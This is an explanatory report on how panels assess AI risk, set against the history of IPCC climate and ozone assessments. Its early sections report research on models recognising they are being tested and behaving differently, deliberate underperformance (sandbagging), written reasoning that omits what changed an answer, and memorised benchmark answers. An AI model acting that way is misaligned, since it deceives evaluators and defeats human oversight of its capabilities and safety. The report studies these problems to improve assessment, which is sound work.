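This ability is called evaluation awareness, and a model can have it without acting on it. Li and colleagues asked the models outright whether a conversation was a test, but a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question while working. For that reason they treat their scores as an upper limit, though this holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Their examples of real use came from public collections that probably differ from any company's actual traffic. The scores also depended on details that should not matter. For instance, the identity of the AI model in the real conversations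 accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they detect a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signal that it was in a test changed its behaviour on safety questions. A model may also behave worse in a test because it has inferred that a simulation has no consequences, so alarming results are open to doubt as well as reassuring ones.

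*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend), because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. That refusal was more useful to a government than a pass would have been. Assessors would be more useful still if they routinely published, beside each safety result, a measure of how far the model recognised that it was being tested, as Li and colleagues recommend.

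### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Benchmarks cost little to run and let anyone compare models on the same questions, which is why they appear in nearly every account of AI progress. They become less useful as scores approach the maximum, because a test on which every leading model scores 95 per cent cannot show which is better. The UN panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent.

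The tasks used to test AI systems are sometimes faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of AI coding ability, consists of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI selected with the help of expert engineers, three of whom reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In many cases, the marking software rejected correct solutions, for example because they did not use a function name that the problem had never mentioned.

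That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A flawless programmer who had never seen the answers could therefore expect to score little more than 84 per cent, and the best models had already scored 80.9 per cent. The auditors also found that some models had been exposed to answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered nearly impossible to solve from the description alone. All three models they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of the problems or the official solutions from memory.

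OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its advice. Some tests rejected good work, while others passed incomplete work. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the top model passed.

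OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but it published worked examples, and outsiders can inspect the public tasks. A panel that had cited either benchmark would have been wrong about how much that benchmark measured, and probably could not have known without a similar audit. Large gains across several independent benchmarks are still good evidence that models have improved, but a difference of a few points on one benchmark is not.

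### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. If the model succeeds, and the assessor has ruled out a memorised answer or a marking error, then it has the capability. One success in fifty attempts may be enough, because a criminal can also make fifty attempts.

A failure is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model failed with those instructions, tools and number of attempts. Somebody else may find a better way to ask. In the work on test recognition, for example, some models scored up to 0.08 higher when Li and colleagues chose questions to suit each model instead of using the same list for all, although the models had not changed. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

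These evaluations therefore show only the minimum a model can do. To argue that it can't do more, an assessor has to show how hard the testers tried, including how long they spent, whether they retrained the model to bring out hidden abilities and whether they gave it the tools a determined attacker would have. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" means little without those details. Several companies added precautionary safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 because their tests could not rule out dangerous abilities.

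### Controlled trials with people

A capable model may still be of little use to the person asking. The best way to find out whether it helps is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off.

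In the AI group, 5.2 per cent of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. Leading models had beaten experts on written biology tests, so a panel relying on those tests would have expected a very different result. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

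This result leaves open whether AI helps novices, because only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. That is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though by margins that could be due to chance, and tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference, or may have more than doubled the chance of success.

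Such a trial can support a claim about cause and effect better than the other evidence can. But its results apply to the people and models it tested. Hong and colleagues did not test trained biologists or groups working together, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. The trial is most useful for correcting benchmarks, because it gives panels a measured example of how far a model's score on a written test can be from the practical help it provides.

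### Records of use and incidents

Some faults appear only once people use a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents relying on out-of-date information, a fault that testing before release may well miss. Records of real incidents also avoid arguments about whether a test was realistic. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, showed that AI agents could carry out such an attack outside a laboratory.

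Incident records can't normally give a rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many uses went well. If reports double in a year, the systems may have got worse, more people may have used them, or journalists may have taken more interest. Victims may not realise that AI was involved, and a company may prefer not to mention it. A record with no disasters is also weak evidence about rare disasters, for the reason Littlewood and Strigini gave.

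The UN panel notes that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep incident databases, and that the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Developers could also share anonymous totals of what people use their models for, so that incidents could be compared with overall use, but they have no common standard for doing so. Developers don't have these figures for open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

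### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. If they could do this fully, an assessor would not have to rely on tests that a model might recognise as tests. They have explained some behaviours this way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first formed an internal representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered Sacramento.

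That is good evidence, because they made a prediction, intervened and got the predicted result. But they report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also relies on a simplified copy of the model, which may leave out what matters. Littlewood and Strigini had raised a similar problem with mathematical proofs about software, which apply to a formal description of a product and may miss something in the product itself.

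A less demanding method is the probe, a simple way to measure one property of a model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues built probes for evaluation awareness in six open-weight models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The team measured the average difference in internal activity between the two and used it to sort new prompts. At the best point in each model, the probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. A probe pointing in a random direction did not do this.

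Pushing the models' internal activity towards the "test" side made them write more often about being tested, which suggests the probe had found something connected with awareness. But real conversations and honesty tests also differ in subject and style, and the probe may have partly detected those differences. A comparison with a random direction does not rule this out.

Probes also find only what researchers have thought to look for. If they search a model for signs of deception and find none, the model may not be deceptive, or its deception may take a form that the probe does not detect. As in tests of capability, failure to find something is weak evidence that it is absent. Nobody can yet list everything a large model has learned to do, and an assessor would need something close to such a list to certify that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour.

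### Can the model's own account be trusted?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals a lot. OpenAI's auditors suspected that GPT-5.2 had seen benchmark answers partly because its written reasoning mentioned a software feature that came from a later release and was not described in the problem. Researchers have also found written reasoning that says a task looks like a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such statements in one of its models rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

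A model's written reasoning can contain nothing suspicious and still leave out something that changed its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from that year, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about a quarter of those cases. In the other three-quarters, the reasoning would have misled a reader about how the model reached its answer.

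Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap. Their probes picked up a difference between tests and real use in all six models, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The prompts with the strongest internal signal were not the ones on which the models wrote about being tested, and in most of the models the link was no stronger than it was for a random direction. Either the models register tests without mentioning them or the probes measure something other than awareness, and the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. An assessor should therefore take an incriminating passage seriously but give little weight to the absence of one.

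### What developers hold back

Most outside researchers can only send requests to a leading closed model and read the replies. According to the UN panel, developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Drug companies also test their own products, but regulators set the requirements and can demand the raw data.

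| What developers often keep to themselves | What an assessor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Check whether it contained the answers to a benchmark |
| The model's numbers and internal activity | Run probes and interventions |
| Versions from earlier in training | Find out when a behaviour first appeared |
| A version without safeguards | Measure what a user could do after getting past them |
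| The full written reasoning | Look for signs of cheating or test recognition |
| Records of real use | Make tests more realistic and estimate failure rates |

Heidari and colleagues show why the third row matters. The makers of the Olmo models publish versions from several stages of training, so the team could look for evaluation awareness in each. They found some in the earliest version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It became clearer after the model was trained on example answers, and changed little after that. Outsiders can repeat this on a closed model only if the developer gives them the earlier versions.

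Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Someone who stole the numbers that make up a model could remove its safeguards, rivals could copy its training methods, and records of use contain people's private conversations. These reasons weigh more heavily against publishing such material than against letting a few trusted evaluators work on the company's premises under supervision. The company would still need to let the evaluators choose their own tests and report the results without needing its approval.

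Deeper access would not be enough to certify a model as safe. Heidari and colleagues had every number in the models they studied and still could not say for certain what their probe had found. But access would let panels settle many smaller questions they now have to leave open, such as whether a model scored well on a test because it had memorized the answers. A panel that cannot demand access can publish what it asked each developer for and what each refused.

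## How well has climate assessment served governments?

The bodies that assess AI are too new to have a track record, but the IPCC has been making projections since 1990, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened. Its projections of global temperature have held up well. Its advice on sea level was much less useful for several years, and in 2007 it published a wrong date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers.

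### Projections of warming

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic test of old projections. It covered 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2001, 14 from research papers and one from each of the IPCC's first three reports. It compared the rate of warming each had projected for the years after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest, with the rate in five records of observed temperature. A projection passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten passed, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

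A good climate model can fail this test if the emissions assumed for carbon dioxide, methane and other pollutants are wrong. Those emissions depend on the economy, which physicists aren't expected to predict. The team therefore ran a second test based on forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. They divided each model's warming by the rise in human-caused forcing used in its projection, then multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They did the same with observed warming and the best estimates of actual forcing. This corrects for errors in emissions and in how much of each gas stays in the air, since both affect forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

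The best-known case is a projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Congress in 1988. Its middle scenario, which he considered the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. But forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance that drives warming) also rose about 27 per cent faster in the scenario than in reality, mainly because the scenario included too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Correcting for this difference, by dividing 1.54 by 1.27, reduces the overestimate to roughly 20 per cent, which is within the uncertainty.

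All three IPCC projections passed both tests, although the 1990 report had assumed that forcing would rise 55 per cent faster than it did. The tests are fairly easy to pass, however, because a projection with a wide margin of error is less likely to fail. Some early models also did well partly by luck. Four from the 1970s left out the delay while the oceans warm up, which exaggerates warming, and ignored every gas except carbon dioxide, which understates it. A water ministry also needs to know about rainfall in its own region, and tests of global average temperature provide little evidence about that.

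Even so, governments had good reason to rely on projections of roughly how much warming a given emissions path would cause. Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models systematically overestimated or underestimated warming, and they published their data and code so others could check.

### Forty years of uncertainty about climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, under the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The committee based its estimate on climate models from two groups and a good deal of judgment.

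The IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, in 1990, 1995 and 2001: 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2007 it raised the lower end to 2°C, then in 2013 it went back to 1.5°C and declined to give a best estimate because different kinds of evidence disagreed. In 2021 it gave a much narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C (Allan et al., 2021). It reached that range by combining evidence from temperature records, ancient climates and the physics of clouds, rather than taking it directly from the latest models, several of which had sensitivities above 5°C.

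After 42 years of extensive research, the best estimate was the same as that of Charney's committee. Governments could use the advice throughout because even the low end of the range meant substantial warming. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of heat, so the rise of roughly 50 per cent since before the industrial era should eventually produce a little under 60 per cent of the warming from a doubling. That is about 0.9°C if a doubling causes 1.5°C of warming, and 2.6°C if it causes 4.5°C. A government that planned to keep burning coal would face further warming in either case, though the uncertainty affected how quickly it needed to stop.

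The IPCC also expressed the remaining uncertainty in a form that ministers could use. Warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so scientists can calculate a "carbon budget" for any temperature limit. Allan and colleagues estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit another 300 billion tonnes and have an 83 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C. The budget was 500 billion tonnes for a 50 per cent chance and 900 billion for a 17 per cent chance. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, those budgets would last roughly 7, 12 and 22 years. The IPCC left governments to decide how much risk to accept.

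The 1.5 to 4.5°C range may have lasted partly because of habit as well as evidence, since people tend to stay close to an established number until strong evidence forces them away from it. Some research pointed to much higher values. In 2005, one large set of model runs gave a probability of nearly 5 per cent that climate sensitivity exceeded 8°C, but the IPCC paid little attention in its 2007 report to what that would mean. Governments could decide whether to cut emissions at all without this information, but they needed it to decide how much to spend on avoiding a catastrophe.

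### The sea-level number that left out the ice

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise global sea level by about 5 metres. In 2001 the IPCC treated it as stable for the coming century, and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might disintegrate after that. In early 2002, much of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce the break-up or the way a floating shelf holds back the glaciers behind it.

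*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes at least four options the IPCC had for estimating sea-level rise in its 2007 report. The panel could use the models and warn readers about their faults, try several rougher methods and show all the results, or publish a number and describe it as a probable minimum. Instead, it added up the contributions it could calculate reasonably well, mainly the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, and assumed that the ice sheets would keep flowing at about their recent speed.

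The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. It noted in the table of projections that these figures excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and explained in the text that there was no consensus on how large such changes might be. It added that the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the extra ice flow grew in step with temperature, and that larger rises were possible. The corresponding range in 2001 had been 9 to 88 cm, so the headline range had narrowed and its upper end had fallen even though scientists had become less sure about the ice.

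Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues objected within months in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist, had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. The group argued that seeking consensus emphasizes expected outcomes, and that any published number then becomes fixed in policymakers' minds. Consensus had helped when governments still doubted that people were warming the planet. Once governments accepted this, they needed to know about the extreme possibilities, which experts tend to disagree about. The group said the IPCC could have used past observations or structured expert judgment where the models failed. They also suggested shorter reports on particular dangers, perhaps from competing teams, with full assessments no more than once a decade.

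Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the volume, and several of its authors called this misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), and pointed to the warnings in the text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people were quoting the 59 cm maximum without any warning. In an interview with Peck (2007), *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, Oppenheimer had already given the example of Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of climate policy, who was using the published range to argue that sea-level rise was no great problem. Solomon and her colleagues were right that the report disclosed the omission, but readers who didn't notice the disclosure could still be misled.

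Pressure to agree does not seem to have been the cause. None of the people interviewed for *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) mentioned any. The earlier view collapsed mainly because of the new observations, though a new team of writers and a new arrangement of chapters made it harder to replace. Several of the report's writers said in interviews that leaving out a number was the best judgment they could make then, and some of the research that might have supported one missed the report's deadline. But the physical scientists could have published a range of outcomes and said how confident they were in them, as the IPCC's working group on impacts did despite similar ignorance about the long-term future of the ice sheets.

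The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, thought the problem had begun earlier. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), she blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report and a failure in 2007 to explain what had changed and why. The IPCC's scientists did not need to agree about the ice to explain this. They only had to say that they had previously thought the ice sheet would stay stable for a century and were no longer sure.

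Later reports gradually put the ice back.

| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice-sheet change |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Judged West Antarctica stable for the century |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Left any speeding up out of the range |
| 2013 | 26–82 cm | Included some; a collapse of Antarctic ice could add several tens of centimetres |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | Included some; a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" |

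The start and end dates differ slightly between reports, and each range covers several emissions scenarios. The most important change is in the last row. The 2021 report gives a figure for the worst case in a world with very high emissions, with low confidence, even though its authors still could not agree on a probability. An engineer designing a flood barrier can use that figure to check what would happen if the barrier were too low, and whether it could be raised later.

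The IPCC took 14 years to get from the 2007 table to that figure, while others moved faster. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, listed four broad assessments that put the possible sea-level rise by 2100 above one metre, including one by a Dutch government commission. The Netherlands, where much of the land lies below sea level, had its own experts. Poorer countries with low coasts relied more on the IPCC, which had given them a range that covered only part of the risk.

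### Do assessments understate danger?

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level case is part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and objectivity so highly that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Researchers lose more standing by raising a false alarm than by missing a real one, and a group writing by consensus may be even more cautious.

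The main evidence that the IPCC has underestimated some effects of climate change comes from comparing its projections with events. Its 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster in summer than any model in the 2007 report had simulated. No IPCC projection had yet included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although frozen ground holds about twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

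Interviewed about scientists' motives, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the ones they published. NASA had learned the consequences of a false alarm in 1992, when it warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The winter turned out warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. Hansen (2007) suspected that competition for research funding also encouraged caution. After the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that West Antarctica might disintegrate, it seemed to Hansen that the scientists who called for caution were more successful at winning funds.

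*A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) reports on interviews with nine IPCC contributors between October 2024 and January 2025. Asked why recent changes in the climate had been worse than projected, interviewees said that some individual models had allowed for them. The IPCC's summary of the models leaves out the extreme results at either end, so its readers never saw those projections.

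This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a few quantities, several of the comparisons use overlapping data, and ten or fifteen years is a short time for judging a climate projection. Oppenheimer also co-wrote both *Climate change prediction* and the study of the Antarctic dispute, so neither independently supports his original criticism.

Tests of past temperature projections found no general bias towards too little warming, and most of the older projections had assumed that carbon dioxide would rise faster than it did. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming and too much sea level rise. In 2007, the IPCC said that people had more likely than not contributed to an increase in the most intense hurricanes. A group of ten specialists with a wide range of views was more hesitant in 2010, and by 2012 the IPCC itself had only low confidence in the link.

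The clearest case of exaggeration is the claim that the Himalayan glaciers had a "very high" likelihood of disappearing by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Excessive scientific restraint can't explain this mistake. The authors took the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Some reviewers queried the passage before publication, but it stayed in.

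Critics used the error to cast doubt on the whole 2007 report. *An Open Letter from Scientists in the United States* (2010) replied that a handful of mistakes among hundreds of sound statements did not undermine the main conclusion that the climate was warming. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the volume on impacts and found that its key conclusions were still valid.

*Climate change assessments* (2010), the InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC, examined procedures and did not re-examine the science. A committee of twelve, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, met three times and finished within about four months. It found that the impacts volume assigned high confidence to some statements with little evidence behind them, and that some statements were too vague to be proved wrong. The committee recommended that the three working groups describe uncertainty in the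 same way, and that the IPCC be more open about how it chose its authors and sources. It also called for stronger management and a quicker response to mistakes, because the IPCC had taken nearly two months to admit the glacier error after the first prominent reports of it.

These cases do not support a general rule that assessments understate danger. The physical scientists were too cautious about ice, while some of the authors writing about impacts accepted bad news too readily. A government therefore can't correct for bias by raising every figure a little. It has to ask how the authors arrived at each figure, and in particular what they left out because they could not agree on it.

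Outsiders can spot a false statement more easily than an omission, which doesn't make any sentence in the report false. Anyone who knew about glaciers could see that 2035 was an absurd date for the Himalayan glaciers to disappear, and the IPCC withdrew it less than three years after publishing it.

### Strains inside the IPCC

The IPCC's first report gave governments a common understanding of the science from which to negotiate the 1992 climate convention, according to Hughes and colleagues. This presumably helped, though it is hard to know what governments would have done without the report. Later reports informed the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But emissions kept rising, and in 2022 some researchers argued that scientists should stop producing assessments that governments do not act on.

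Several of the people Bremer and Wagner interviewed share the frustration, if not the conclusion. They do large amounts of unpaid work on reports whose central finding has changed little since 1990. Some feel that the evidence clearly shows what governments should do, and resent the rule that they may inform policy but not prescribe it. Most of the nine interviewees were senior men based in Europe, and five had worked on the physical science, so they can't speak for the thousands of people who have contributed to the reports. Their complaints do show that once an assessment answers its original question, governments need answers to different ones. In 1988 governments asked whether people were changing the climate. Now that they have been told so, ministers want to know which measures will work in their own country and who should pay for them, questions on which physicists have no special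 authority.

The IPCC's structure makes its reports harder for governments to use. Its three working groups operate largely on their own, and they have sometimes divided the world into different regions or used different concepts. An official who wants to compare the expected heat in one region with the cost of adapting to it may find that the two working groups' reports don't match. The IPCC has tried to address this with special reports on subjects such as cities, land and oceans, but these add to the workload.

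### What does not carry over to AI

The climate record is encouraging for scientific assessment in general, but it depends on conditions that AI panels do not have, most importantly well-understood physics. Hausfather and colleagues could separate a wrong guess about pollution from a wrong climate model because physicists know roughly how much energy each gas traps. If a panel predicts in 2026 that AI will cause a certain number of serious cyberattacks by 2030, and the true number is three times higher, there are several possible reasons. Developers may have trained more powerful models than expected, the same models may have been more dangerous than expected, or criminals may have become more eager to use them. No accepted equation links these factors, so nobody could correct for one and test the others.

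Physics also limited how much climate scientists could disagree. The top of Charney's range was three times the bottom, and both ends meant warming. On AI, the UN panel reports economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, and experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible. A panel can still publish a range when views differ this much, but the range may not help governments decide what to do.

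Climate scientists also work largely from public data that oil companies do not control. Several independent groups maintain global temperature records, so a sceptic who distrusts one can check it against another. An outsider who doubts an AI company's figures about its own model often has no independent data to check them against.

Time may be the hardest difference to overcome. The longest test of a past climate projection covered 40 years, and the researchers left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years was too short to tell much. AI panels will never have ten years of observations of a model that is still in wide use. They also have less time to correct an omission. The IPCC took six years to include some of the missing ice in its range, and the ice sheets did not change fundamentally during that time. Six years before the first full International AI Safety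 Report in January 2025, OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page.

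## What do ozone and biodiversity assessments show about advising on incomplete science?

The IPCC could rely on well-understood physics, but the scientists who advised governments on the ozone layer had less established science to rely on. Their models left out the reactions that did the most damage, and their estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose and fell for a decade. Governments still signed a treaty in 1987, and it worked. Biodiversity experts face a different kind of gap, because nobody knows even roughly how many species there are.

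### From hypothesis to treaty

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air between about 12 and 50 km up, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are artificial gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. They are not poisonous, do not burn and react with almost nothing.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, argued that this stability was the danger. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

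Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step and can repeat the cycle, so a few parts per billion of chlorine can control the amount of ozone, which is thousands of times more abundant. Ozone loss is also slow to stop. Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, puts the lifetime of one common CFC at about 50 years, because only about a tenth of the air below passes through the upper stratosphere every five years. Governments that waited for visible damage would therefore face decades of it.

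The US National Academy of Sciences made several estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs. Jacobs (1980) reports the first two in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, and a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology gives the others.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
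| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept revising their laboratory measurements of how fast particular reactions run. Ralph Cicerone, who had helped to work out the chlorine reactions, reviewed the science in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982). He put the loss at perhaps 6 per cent and said he would not be surprised if the figure kept going up and down. But he saw no serious doubt that chlorine was attacking ozone at a height of about 40 km, and noted that the basic hypothesis had survived seven years of re-examination.

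The Academy's 1976 report supported the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978 anyway. The case for further regulation then seemed to weaken. A 1981 industry review, hosted online by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), reported that three separate analyses had found no fall in ozone during the 1970s. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, recalls that some members of Congress seized on the Academy's lower estimate in 1982 to argue against regulating CFCs. A minister could reasonably have read the 1984 report and seen no urgency.

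In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from their station at Halley Bay. Ozone there in early spring had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. Until then, as Solomon recounts, scientists had expected losses of a few per cent to become observable in the twenty-first century.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that most scientists still regarded the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, since it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. An expedition was still taking measurements over Antarctica when the treaty was signed. About two weeks later it announced that it had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal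 ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and halons, a related family of gases containing bromine, were responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen slightly since 1969.

Benedick concludes that governments acted on theory before they had proof. They did act before the cause of the ozone hole was proven, but the hole itself had been public knowledge for two years and very likely influenced some of the negotiators.

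### The chemistry that the models lacked

At any given moment, most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. The models of the early 1980s included only reactions between gases. In those reactions, chlorine destroys ozone mostly near 40 km, but most ozone lies between 10 and 30 km, so the models predicted a small total loss and no unusual loss over Antarctica.

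In the Antarctic winter the stratosphere gets cold enough, below about −73°C, for thin clouds to form between 12 and 25 km, in the middle of the ozone layer. In 1986 Susan Solomon, who later co-chaired the IPCC's 2007 volume on physical science, proposed with several colleagues that the two harmless compounds react with each other on the surfaces of these clouds:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms that attack ozone. The nitrogen that would normally bind the chlorine again is held in nitric acid (HNO₃). Measurements ruled out two explanations that other scientists had suggested. The air over Antarctica was sinking, so it was not bringing up ozone-poor air from below, and it contained too little nitrogen oxide for a burst of solar activity to have produced extra.

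Some of the clues to the ozone hole were old. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott described one of these iridescent clouds in his diary in 1911. In 1978 the physicist John Noxon reported a steep drop in nitrogen dioxide towards the poles that nobody could explain. Solomon thinks scientists might have predicted the hole if they had understood that drop. Cicerone also warned in his appendix that no one had yet detected chlorine nitrate in the atmosphere, although the calculations depended on it.

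The Academy's estimates ranged from 2 to 16.5 per cent, mostly because of uncertainty about reactions that chemists already knew. The range did not account for any reaction that every model left out. The unexplained observations were a better warning that the estimates might be wrong, and an assessment body that publishes a range of model results should list such observations beside it.

### Why the treaty could work anyway

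The Montreal Protocol at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999 and to stop increasing their use of three halons. These limits were far too weak. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 before the ozone collapsed, and by the late 1980s it had reached 3. According to Benedick, even holding it at 3 parts per billion would have made the ozone hole permanent.

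The negotiators had allowed for the possibility that their limits were wrong. The treaty obliges its members to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels beforehand. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without each country having to ratify the change, though adding a chemical takes a formal amendment. Under these rules they soon replaced the halving with a complete phase-out, and the list grew from 8 chemicals to more than 90. The reviews continue, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) is among the more recent. Because revisions were planned, scientists could say that they had underestimated the problem without discrediting the treaty.

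The advice also came in a form that negotiators could use. According to the National Academies, scientists gave the officials preparing policy three cases: emissions keep growing by several per cent a year, grow half as fast, or stay at the current level. Officials could compare the cases even if the model was somewhat wrong about all of them.

Benedick gives much of the credit to *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a nearly 1,100-page assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries. Until then, the European Community had relied largely on data from its own chemical companies. Benedick's delegation once found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. A shared assessment made the companies' figures harder to defend. In the summer of 1987, he recommended a similar body for climate. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental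 rules liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science.

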